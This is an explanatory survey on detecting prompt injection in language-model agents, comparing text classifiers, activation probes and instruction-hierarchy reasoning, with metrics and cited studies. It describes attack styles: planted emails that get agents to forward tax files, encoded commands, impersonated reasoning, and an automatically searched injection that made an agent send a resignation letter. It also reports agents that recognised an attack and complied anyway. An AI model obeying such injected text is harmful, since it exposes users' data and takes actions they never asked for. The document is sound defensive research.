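# Detecting injected instructions in language models: reasoning about their source compared with separate classifiers

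## Injected instructions and the two ways of detecting them

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a language model's input to make the model follow instructions its legitimate user or operator did not give. The term dates from 2022. Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content it reads while working, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, except that it deceives a model instead of a person.

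The problem is most serious for agents, which are language models that can operate software on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox, and one message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward a file of tax documents to an outside address. A competent human assistant would ignore the odd request or mention it in the summary, but an agent may forward the file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes nearly the same hypothetical case, and attackers have since targeted real inboxes. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports on a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a single email carried both a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for whatever assistant summarised the mailbox. Barracuda did not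 say how widespread the campaign was.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. For the inbox task, the sequence contains the operator's standing instructions (the system text), the user's request for a summary, the emails that the mail tool returned, and any reasoning the model has written so far. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this sequence as the model's entire universe. The model computes a likely next token from the sequence, appends it and repeats. It processes the stranger's sentence about the tax file through the same computation as the user's request for a summary.

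*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the data can never run as a command. A language model has no separate input for data, so David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

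Developers instead use role tags, which are markers in the input that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The tags also determine how much authority the text has. OpenAI's harmony format, for example, ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and puts the model's reasoning in a separate channel. Tool text ranks last because the model should use it as information and never follow it as instructions. Developers train models to follow this instruction hierarchy, in which more trusted sources override less trusted ones. But the tags are only tokens in the same input, and a model respects them only to the extent that it has learned to in training. The stranger's email has a tool tag but reads like a user's request, and models have also been trained extensively to carry out such requests.

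Provenance means where a piece of text came from, and therefore what authority it has to give instructions. The same words can be an injection or not, depending on their provenance. A request to forward the tax file is ordinary when the user types it, but an attack when a stranger emails it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, add that the user's task matters as much as the sender. If a document asks the reader to send off the completed report, that line is only content when the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command when the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. OpenAI therefore advises against telling an agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed, since this gives a little of the user's authority to anyone who can send an email. A trusted source doesn't guarantee a safe instruction either. Chang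 and colleagues describe an attack written in invisible characters inside a legitimate add-on that the user had accepted.

### What each approach takes in and returns

A separate classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, takes a passage and returns a score for how likely it is to contain an injection. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, describes the common arrangement, in which the detector receives one string of text, keeps no memory of earlier requests and has no access to what the main model does next. The software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes it on unchanged. In the inbox example, the classifier receives only the stranger's email and returns a score such as 0.97, and the software blocks the email before it reaches the agent.

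An activation probe returns the same kind of score as a text classifier, but its input is a language model's internal activity instead of the text. It belongs with the classifiers, although its input can contain traces of the user's request and the role tags, which a text classifier given only the email doesn't receive.

Reasoning about the source uses more information than a separate classifier does, and its output is less tidy. A general language model takes in the email, the user's request and whatever the system records about the sender. It writes out who is speaking and whether that party may give orders, then decides. This model may be the agent itself, in which case it produces no score, and its reasoning is reflected in what it does. It summarises the stranger's email, may mention the request in it, and leaves the tax file where it is. Or the model may be an LLM judge, a separate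 general model prompted to decide whether a passage contains an injection. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites one judge system, SelfDefend, which runs a second language model solely to classify the main model's input.

Some detectors do not fit neatly into either group. Llama Guard 3-1B is a language model that its developers fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower task) to sort text into safety categories. It is better treated as a classifier, because it takes in a passage and outputs a label with no reasoning about the sender. It is less convenient than a small classifier in one respect, because Shire and Kim could not get an adjustable score from it and had to leave it out of their ranking measure.

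A judge that immediately answers yes or no doesn't fit neatly into either method. It is a general model whose prompt can include the user's task and the sender, but it does no explicit reasoning. It is mainly useful as a control for testing whether reasoning helps. If the same judge does better when it reasons first, the reasoning probably helped, but if a reasoning judge beats a small classifier, the cause could just as easily be the judge's size, its training or the extra information in its prompt. A reasoning judge that is given just the email's text can only guess at an instruction's source from the wording.

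### Five styles of attack

The request in the stranger's email could take several forms, and detectors differ a good deal in which ones they catch. The forms are not sharply separated. Shire and Kim defined their own six types of attack and had two annotators sort 150 attacks into them, and the annotators agreed on 81% of the attacks.

*Overt overrides* openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. They are the largest type in Shire and Kim's collection, at 29% of about 18,000 injections, and the easiest to detect by matching phrases. Munirathinam tested a home-built open-source tool and found that fixed text patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides, but only 35–45% of subtler injections that lacked the telltale words.

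*Disguised text* carries an instruction in a form that a filter or a human reader fails to recognise, such as an encoding or another language. Mascellino reports that the methods Barracuda frequently found were comments in the email's underlying code, invisible styling, zero-width characters and Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Chang and colleagues distinguish between hiding an instruction from people and hiding it from a detector. A person looking at the rendered page won't see an instruction in a code comment, but a detector that reads the code will. An encoded instruction may be visible to everyone, yet a small detector may miss it because it cannot decode the text, even though the larger model behind it can. In one documented case, an agent rejected a destructive command in plain words, then decoded and ran an encoded version of it.

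*Requests that blend into the task* contain no suspicious vocabulary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring paperwork and presents the transfer of an employee's details as a routine compliance step. In tests where the user had asked for research into the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than commands. An injected request can also corrupt the user's task without adding an action. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with an instruction to report a lower total than the one on the page. The agent still produces the summary the user asked for, but with the wrong total.

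*Imitation of a trusted speaker* leaves the request visible but makes it appear to come from a source the model trusts. Part of the stranger's email might be written to look like a message from the user or the operator, either by imitating their style or by claiming to be from them. It might also be written to look like the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues built attacks of this last kind by placing fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's style, inside web pages and user messages.

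*Strings found by automated search* are grouped by how they are produced, and they range from fluent prose to gibberish. A program generates a candidate, tests it on the target, and keeps what works. OpenAI trained a language model to do this against its own browser agent. The attacking model sends a candidate to a simulator, gets back a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the candidate several times before committing to an attack. One resulting attack was an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

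That search is one form of adaptive attack, an attack revised in response to the defence it faces. Shire and Kim's test is static, because they fixed the attacks beforehand and the attacker learns nothing from the detector. Either kind of test can report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model do what the attacker wanted, such as the 50% for the restructuring email. This rate measures the whole system, and the agent may ignore an injection that the detector missed, so the detector also has to be measured separately.

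### Measuring a detector

Take a million inputs, of which 1,000 contain injections, and a detector that flags 90% of the injections and 1% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Recall is the share of real injections that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000. Both numbers sound respectable. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real injections, and it comes to 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $b$ the base rate (the proportion of inputs that contain an injection), then

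$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is one in a thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For even half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2pr/(p+r)$ with $p$ for precision and $r$ for recall, so it also depends on the base rate. This detector would score about 0.94 on a test set that is half injections, but the same detector scores 0.15 on the million inputs. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for a detector they had fine-tuned from DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model. Its F1 on held-out test data was 0.988. Its precision was 0.893 with one injection to every nine harmless inputs, and 0.070 with one to every 999.

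They call the one-in-a-thousand figure realistic, though the true rate surely varies a lot between a private mailbox and a public support address. The qualitative point holds for most plausible rates. False alarms become a bigger problem when a task involves many inputs. An agent that summarises 50 harmless emails, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, will hit at least one in about 40% of its runs. Long documents have the same problem if a detector reads them in overlapping windows and flags the whole document when it flags any window. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of one such detector, puts the document-level false-alarm rate at 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows and a 1% error rate in each.

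AUROC depends on neither the base rate nor the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random injection above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing how well detectors rank inputs, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats separately from whether they make acceptable decisions to allow or block. A detector can rank inputs almost perfectly and still block too many harmless ones at its chosen threshold. AUROC also averages over false positive rates that would be too high for a working mailbox. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore also reports recall at a 1% false positive rate, on the grounds that a system screening every tool result processes far more harmless results than injected ones. That recall figure is still slightly inflated, because the evaluation sets the threshold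 using the same harmless inputs it then scores, while a real deployment has to set one in advance.

Lowering a detector's false positive rate can greatly reduce the share of injections it catches (its recall). *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, flagged 22.8% of injections and 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold. Adjusting the threshold to lower the false positive rate to 1% cut recall to 12.8%. PromptGuard's developers had reported 71% recall at a 1% false positive rate on their own evaluation data.

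## The case for a separate classifier

Meta has released a successor to the PromptGuard that did so badly in the PromptShield tests. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5% on a private English benchmark of jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training. These were direct attacks, so the result may not carry over to injections in emails. Both versions have 86 million parameters and start from the same family of pretrained model. Meta improved the detector by changing its training, without altering the language models it protects.

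A large part of the case for a separate classifier is its independence from the model it protects. An operator can put one in front of an agent without access to the agent's weights, and can retrain it when a new kind of attack appears. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) first trained a classifier with no examples of encoded attacks or attacks split into pieces. Adding just 24 such examples to the training set raised its score on a test of those attacks from 66.7% to 96.5%. Retraining also works for false alarms. In its guide *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, deepset, the software company that released one of the first public detectors, tells users with unusual legitimate requests to swap in their own harmless examples and retrain.

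Classifiers are also cheap and fast. Groq, a hosting company, lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens on its product page *Prompt Guard 2 86M*. At that price, screening 50 emails of 500 tokens each costs a tenth of a cent. Meta reports that the classifier takes 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on one A100 graphics processor, and that a smaller version takes 19 milliseconds. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a detector built on a general language model takes about a second per item.

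A separate classifier also can't follow instructions in the text it checks. Suppose the stranger's email includes a line telling any security software to approve the message. An LLM judge might comply, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Prompt Guard 2 can't, because it takes only a string and outputs only a label, according to Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. The extra line affects the attack score in the same way as any other words, and may well raise it, since attacks often contain such lines. An attacker can still search for wording that lowers the score, and Meta lists adaptive attacks among the model's limitations. But the worst a fooled classifier can do is pass the email on, because it has no tools and no access to the tax file.

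### From an email to a score

Prompt Guard 2 and the detectors from deepset and the security company Protect AI are all versions of DeBERTa, the small pretrained model that Shire and Kim also used. All three detectors process the stranger's email in the same way. The software splits the text into tokens, and the classifier's encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder then revises these vectors over a series of layers, using information from the tokens on both sides of each token. As a result, "forward" in a request to forward a file gets a different vector from "forward" in "looking forward to it".

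The software also puts a marker at the start of the text, and the marker's final vector $h$ represents the email as a whole. A last linear layer turns $h$ into two numbers, $z_0$ for benign and $z_1$ for malicious, and a standard formula converts those into a probability $p$ that the email is malicious:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}.$$

If $z_0$ is −1.4 and $z_1$ is 2.1, then $p$ is about 0.97. Akhi picks the label with the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on $p$. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can set the threshold at 0.99 and accept more misses.

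Training on labelled examples sets $W$, $b$ and the encoder's weights. When an example is an injection, the training program computes a loss of $-\ln p$. The loss is 0.03 if the classifier gave the example a probability of 0.97 of being an injection, and 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.10. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch. Akhi needed only two passes through 4,212 examples.

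The meaning of a classifier's score depends on what its developers labeled as an injection, which varies between classifiers. deepset used 662 prompts, 263 of them injections. According to its model card, *deberta-v3-base-injection*, the legitimate examples are all questions or keyword searches, which hardly resemble emails. Protect AI drew on about twenty public datasets and added attacks based on research papers and security competitions. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 99.7% recall and 91.6% precision on 20,000 English prompts from datasets outside the training set.

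Meta uses the narrowest definition, under which Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to flag text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful. The narrower definition probably reduces false alarms a great deal, but it excludes some attacks. If the stranger politely asks for the tax documents without mentioning earlier instructions, the correct label under Meta's definition is "benign", even if the agent then sends the file.

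Long inputs are also a problem because Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, about 400 words of English. Meta advises splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The sample code on Protect AI's model card instead cuts the input off at 512 tokens, so an operator who copies it won't scan the rest of a long email.

Splitting a page into windows loses less than cutting it off, but it can still separate a passage from its context. Overlapping the windows can help when a sentence straddles two of them, but not when the meaning of a passage depends on something much further up the page. For example, a request to send the completed form to a certain address is harmless if the top of the page identifies it as a form for job applicants, but the window with the request may not include that introduction. An attacker can also exploit the splitting. Akhi's dataset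 includes attacks that divide an instruction into pieces for the main model to reassemble, and if the pieces land in different windows, no window contains the whole instruction. More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm, as in the 402-window document described earlier.

### Reading the language model's own activity

An activation probe avoids the short window, because the language model has already read everything. While the model processes its input, each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token. Kale and Vishwanath take the vector $h$ at the last token before the agent's reply begins, when the model has read the user's request and the tool result but has not yet written anything. The probe is a linear readout of that vector:

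$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a fitted weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. The probe needs very little compute compared with the billions of operations the model already performs for each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes the same point about misuse classifiers that reuse a model's internal features instead of running a second language model over the text. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool results across many of its products.

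To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most applications built on someone else's closed model. The weights in $w$ are also fitted to one model's vectors, so the operator has to fit a new probe whenever it changes the model, whereas a text classifier works unchanged in front of any model.

Kale and Vishwanath treat a probe as a first filter, which sends suspicious tool results to a slower second check and blocks nothing itself. False alarms then cause delays instead of lost emails, but the delays can be long. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks, and assumed that 1% of tool results carry an attack. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe trained in the usual way would send 315,000 of every million tool results to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. Kale and Vishwanath's own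 probe, trained with many more harmless examples that resemble attacks, would send 74,000.

An operator can choose a better threshold than 0.5 without any examples of attacks, by running the detector on ordinary traffic and picking the score that only 1% of that traffic exceeds. Detection depends on which application the traffic comes from. Kale and Vishwanath also built a simple text filter based on word frequencies and tested it in applications it had not been trained on. The filter flagged 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set on the new application's traffic, but only 38% when the threshold was carried over from the old applications. The probe flagged 74% and 82% respectively, so its threshold transferred much better.

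TaskTracker, an earlier system from Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA, compares the model's activity before and after it reads outside data. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, describe an email assistant as one use. In the inbox example, the software would take one reading when the model has only the user's request for a summary, and another when it has the request plus the stranger's email. If $h(u)$ is the vector for the user's request alone and $h(u, d)$ is the vector once the data $d$ is included, the probe scores the difference:

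$$\Delta = h(u, d) - h(u), \qquad s = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta + b).$$

The subtraction is meant to leave the change that the email caused. This change should be small if the email only supplies facts to summarise, and larger if it adds a task. For both readings, the software wraps the input in an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out, then reads the model's activity before it can answer. This adds processing, though Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the wrapper may not be necessary.

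The researchers trained the probe on encyclopedia paragraphs with ordinary tasks inserted, such as trivia questions, and included no malicious instructions. On test data with malicious requests, jailbreaks and coding tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layers of all six models. Another test suggests that it responds to more than vocabulary. The researchers took questions that had served as injected instructions and put them into harmless prose, as a writer might raise a question and then answer it. The probe could barely separate the two versions using an early layer of one small model, with an AUROC of 0.58, but reached 0.997 using a late layer.

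### Present, likely to succeed, or already successful

A detector's score can refer to whether an injection is present, whether the model will follow it, or whether the model has followed it. For example, a stranger's email that tells an agent to send a tax file contains an injection whether or not the agent follows it. A prediction that the agent will send the file has to be made before the agent acts. The record of the agent's actions then shows whether it sent the file.

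The text classifiers above only detect the presence of injected instructions, and Meta says that the label does not depend on whether an attack is likely to succeed. TaskTracker also mostly detects presence, although its name suggests that it detects a model leaving its task. In a related version of the method, the scores were similar whether or not the model had carried out the injected instruction. *DriftNet* (2026) instead uses the log of an agent's actions and has a separate category for injections that failed. It does not need the model's internals, so it works with closed models, but its warning comes too late if the first suspicious entry in the log is an email with the tax file attached.

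A detector that responds only to successful injections can look broken when it is tested on whether an injection is present. Known-answer detection plants a key in the prompt and checks whether the model still reproduces it after reading the data. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured how well this method detects the presence of an injection, and the result depended on how vulnerable the model was. The AUROC was 0.98 with Gemma2-2B, which injections easily hijack, and 0.50 with Qwen3-8B, which still reproduced the key when an injection was present.

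*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this distinction. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and used a language model to judge whether each response had materially followed the injected instruction. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then adapted five ways of reading a model's internals to the same prompts, and calculated how well each method distinguished successful attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs, and how well it distinguished failed attacks from those inputs. The table gives the AUROC for each.

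| Method and what it reads | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: the last token's vector, trained on injected and clean prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens: attack-related concepts in the model's activity | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
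| Role probe: outside text represented like system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe: the vector just before the reply, trained on whether the latest tool result held an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three detectors did the reverse. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace of being an attack and is also easy for the model to refuse, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and succeeds more often. This matters when choosing a detector, because on Gemma PIShield had by far the best overall AUROC, at 0.935, but Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks.

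Gupta and Tembey attribute the split largely to what each detector learned to recognize. This is plausible but incomplete, because the exposure probe learned to recognize the presence of an injection and still did better on successful attacks. The mix of attacks may also contribute. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which all contained an added passage presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that happened to respond to that passage would seem good at detecting success. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the pattern is the same, so the mix probably doesn't explain the whole split.

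An agent can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but then did nothing to defend against it. Another 31% contained no discussion of the risk. Qwen3-8B is a small model and newer ones may behave better, but this is a good argument for a separate detector, because software can block a flagged tool result whatever the agent decides.

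BASIS, the system that Qin and colleagues built, tries to predict whether the model will comply. It uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current computation. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own pattern. For each head, BASIS adds up the attention that the last input token gives to the instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and to the outside data, $S_{\text{data}}$, and computes

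$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the instructions and 20% to the email has a ratio of 0.75. If the email draws those shares to 20% and 60%, the ratio falls to 0.25.

BASIS then feeds the ratios from all the heads into two linear readouts of the same kind as before. Qin and colleagues trained one on clean and attacked inputs to estimate whether an injection is present, and the other only on attacks, labelled by whether the model had followed them. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. If an email contains an injection that the model seems likely to ignore, BASIS lets it through and the user still gets the summary.

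This avoids many needless refusals. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of a text, and even with the weakest wording of its instructions it resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A presence detector rejected all 322 of those inputs. BASIS rejected 12% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. Across six models and four tasks, the presence score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, while the readout trained for that purpose reached 0.953. A single readout trained on all the inputs to predict success reached 0.949, so most of the benefit comes from training to predict success rather than presence, and very little comes from having two steps.

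There are reasons to be cautious about using BASIS on a real inbox. It was tested on sentiment, translation, summarising and reading comprehension, without tools. An error in those tasks spoils one answer, but a wrong prediction about the tax file can't be undone. The test attacks also seem to have been easy to spot, since Attention Tracker scored a perfect 1.000 for presence in Qin and colleagues' tests, but 0.794 and 0.707 on Gupta and Tembey's two models. Qin and colleagues also ran a small test, on one model and task, in which an attacker had access to the probe scores. The hardest attack got past BASIS and succeeded in 24% of cases, compared with 0.6% for ordinary attacks.

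### The user's request

A text classifier usually receives only the email, without the user's request or any reliable information about the sender. Suppose the email says, "Please send last year's tax documents to this address by Friday." It could come from the user's accountant, after the user has told the agent to give the accountant whatever is needed. Or a stranger could have copied the accountant's wording exactly. The text is the same in both cases, so the classifier returns the same score. If a fraction $q$ of the emails with this wording are injections, blocking them all is wrong in $1-q$ of cases and passing them all is wrong in $q$. Training cannot bring the classifier's error rate on these emails below the smaller of the two, which is 20% if one in five is an injection.

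This is a limit on the input, and supporters of classifiers can reply that the operator should supply more of it. A developer could train a classifier on the user's task, the sender's address and the email together. Akhi does this in part, since many of the training prompts contain the application's task as well as the document. Adding the task is harder with a ready-made detector, because the task and the email have to share 512 tokens. Protect AI also advises against scanning system prompts at all because they cause false positives, presumably since they contain so many legitimate instructions.

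Probes have an advantage here because the activity they read already reflects the user's request. Kale and Vishwanath's text filter was worse than their probe at catching injected requests written in plain prose, without the usual formatting of an attack. BASIS also gets some information about provenance from outside the text, because the software has to label tokens as instructions or data. But this division doesn't determine whose instructions the model should follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues hold that a model should never execute any instruction in the data, however harmless. If the user has told the agent to do whatever the accountant's email asks, that rule forbids the agent from carrying out the accountant's legitimate request.

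## The case for reasoning about where an instruction came from

People who favour reasoning about an instruction's source conclude from examples like the accountant's email that a detector has to consider the user's task, the source of the text and the request together. Even if the accountant did send the email, the right response depends on the task. The agent should send the tax documents if the user has told it to do what the accountant asks, but if the user only wants a summary of the email, it should include the request in the summary and not act on it.

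OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) makes the argument more broadly, tracing prompt injection, requests for disallowed content and attempts to extract private information to one root cause: the model may follow the wrong instruction. On this view, the wording of an attack is incidental. The stranger has no authority over the tax file, however polite the email is, so a model that keeps track of authority could reject a kind of request that nobody has labelled before.

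### Ranking the sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model to prioritize instructions by their source. They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, which lets untrusted code reach private data. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results.

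A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it has the same constraints, rules or goals as the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction *aligned*. They call an instruction *misaligned* if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them, and the model should ignore it where possible and otherwise refuse. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, a user's request for answers in Spanish is aligned, and a demand to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned.

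In "The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024), Wallace et al. trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

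In this first version, Wallace and colleagues used a crude rule for tool results. They assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned, and identified this as something to refine. The rule would also block the accountant's legitimate request, as would the similar rule that Abdelnabi and colleagues favour.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later paper from OpenAI, write the ranking as a procedure. Start with $R_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. If $S_k$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $k$, then

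$$R_k = \begin{cases} S_k \cap R_{k-1} & \text{when some response belongs to both sets,} \\ R_{k-1} & \text{when none does.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a developer tells an AI maths tutor not to give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer. No response satisfies both, so the model drops the student's instruction. The inbox example is harder because an agent could provide both the summary the user wants and the tax file the stranger wants. The procedure only settles conflicts, so an agent that followed it literally would carry out the stranger's request too.

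An operator can close this gap with a higher-ranked instruction to do only what the user has asked for. Wallace and colleagues close it by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. Either way, the model has to work out what the user's request covers, which the message's rank doesn't determine. This is probably the best argument for having the model apply the hierarchy by reasoning.

### Training a model to reason about priority

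In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) object that earlier training taught models to map inputs directly to responses, although the right priority among instructions depends on context. Their models first reason about how the instructions relate to each other, then do the task.

The training data came from an existing set of tasks in which the system message sets a constraint that a short program can check. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. This is an aligned pair. To make a conflicting pair, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the user's message so that it also asks for no special formatting. The system message has priority, so the correct response still has at least eight highlighted sections,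 and the same program can check it. They rewrote half of the 7,192 examples this way. In a sample of 500, about one in eight rewritten pairs contained no real conflict.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and the training program makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The system message included a hint to think step by step about the two messages and to follow the system message if they conflicted. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The checking program scored the answers, and no person or language model judged the reasoning.

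The table compares each trained model with the same model given only the hint. The middle columns give accuracy on the conflicting instructions in IHEval, a separate benchmark. The last two give attack success rates on injections from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to hijack each other's models or extract their secrets. For those tests, every model's system message also included general safety rules.

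| Model | Conflicts, hint only | Conflicts, trained | Injections, hint only | Injections, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% | 57.2% | 54.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 66.0% | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.0% | 92.5% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% | 38.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Training made the smaller models much better at handling conflicts. The largest model barely needed it, since the hint alone had already raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 91.0%. Training made Phi easier to attack, but it also raised the share of ordinary Tensor Trust requests that Phi answered correctly from a third to 72%. Before training, Phi probably resisted attacks partly because it often failed to follow instructions of any kind.

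Zheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. When they gave Qwen3-8B random rewards, its accuracy on conflicts fell to 41.1%. It reached 54.0% when trained on aligned pairs alone, so the conflicting pairs account for more than half of the gain. Training without written reasoning also worsened results on conflicts.

All of this training used conflicts between the system message and the user, but the stranger's email arrives in a tool result. The skill carried over only weakly to conflicting tool results, where training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on IHEval from 33.3% to 38.7%.

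### Making the tasks easy and the attacks hard

Guo and colleagues trained a stronger model, GPT-5-Mini, on a wider range of conflicts. They kept the tasks simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that failures come from wrong priorities rather than hard problems. Each task has a high-ranking message, a blank for a lower-ranking one, and a Python program that checks whether the response obeys the high-ranking message.

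A second model fills in the blank during training. It tries a message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, gets the result of the check and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves.

A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which refusal counts as failure, including one where the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7%, but cut the average score on harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

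Across 16 benchmarks, the full training raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%, and on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, it rose from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the models and revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

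These are large gains, and the internal test is close to the inbox case, since its attacks try to make agents send malicious emails. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the reward depended only on the final response. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to respect the ranking, but it doesn't show how much written reasoning contributed, as opposed to the training as a whole.

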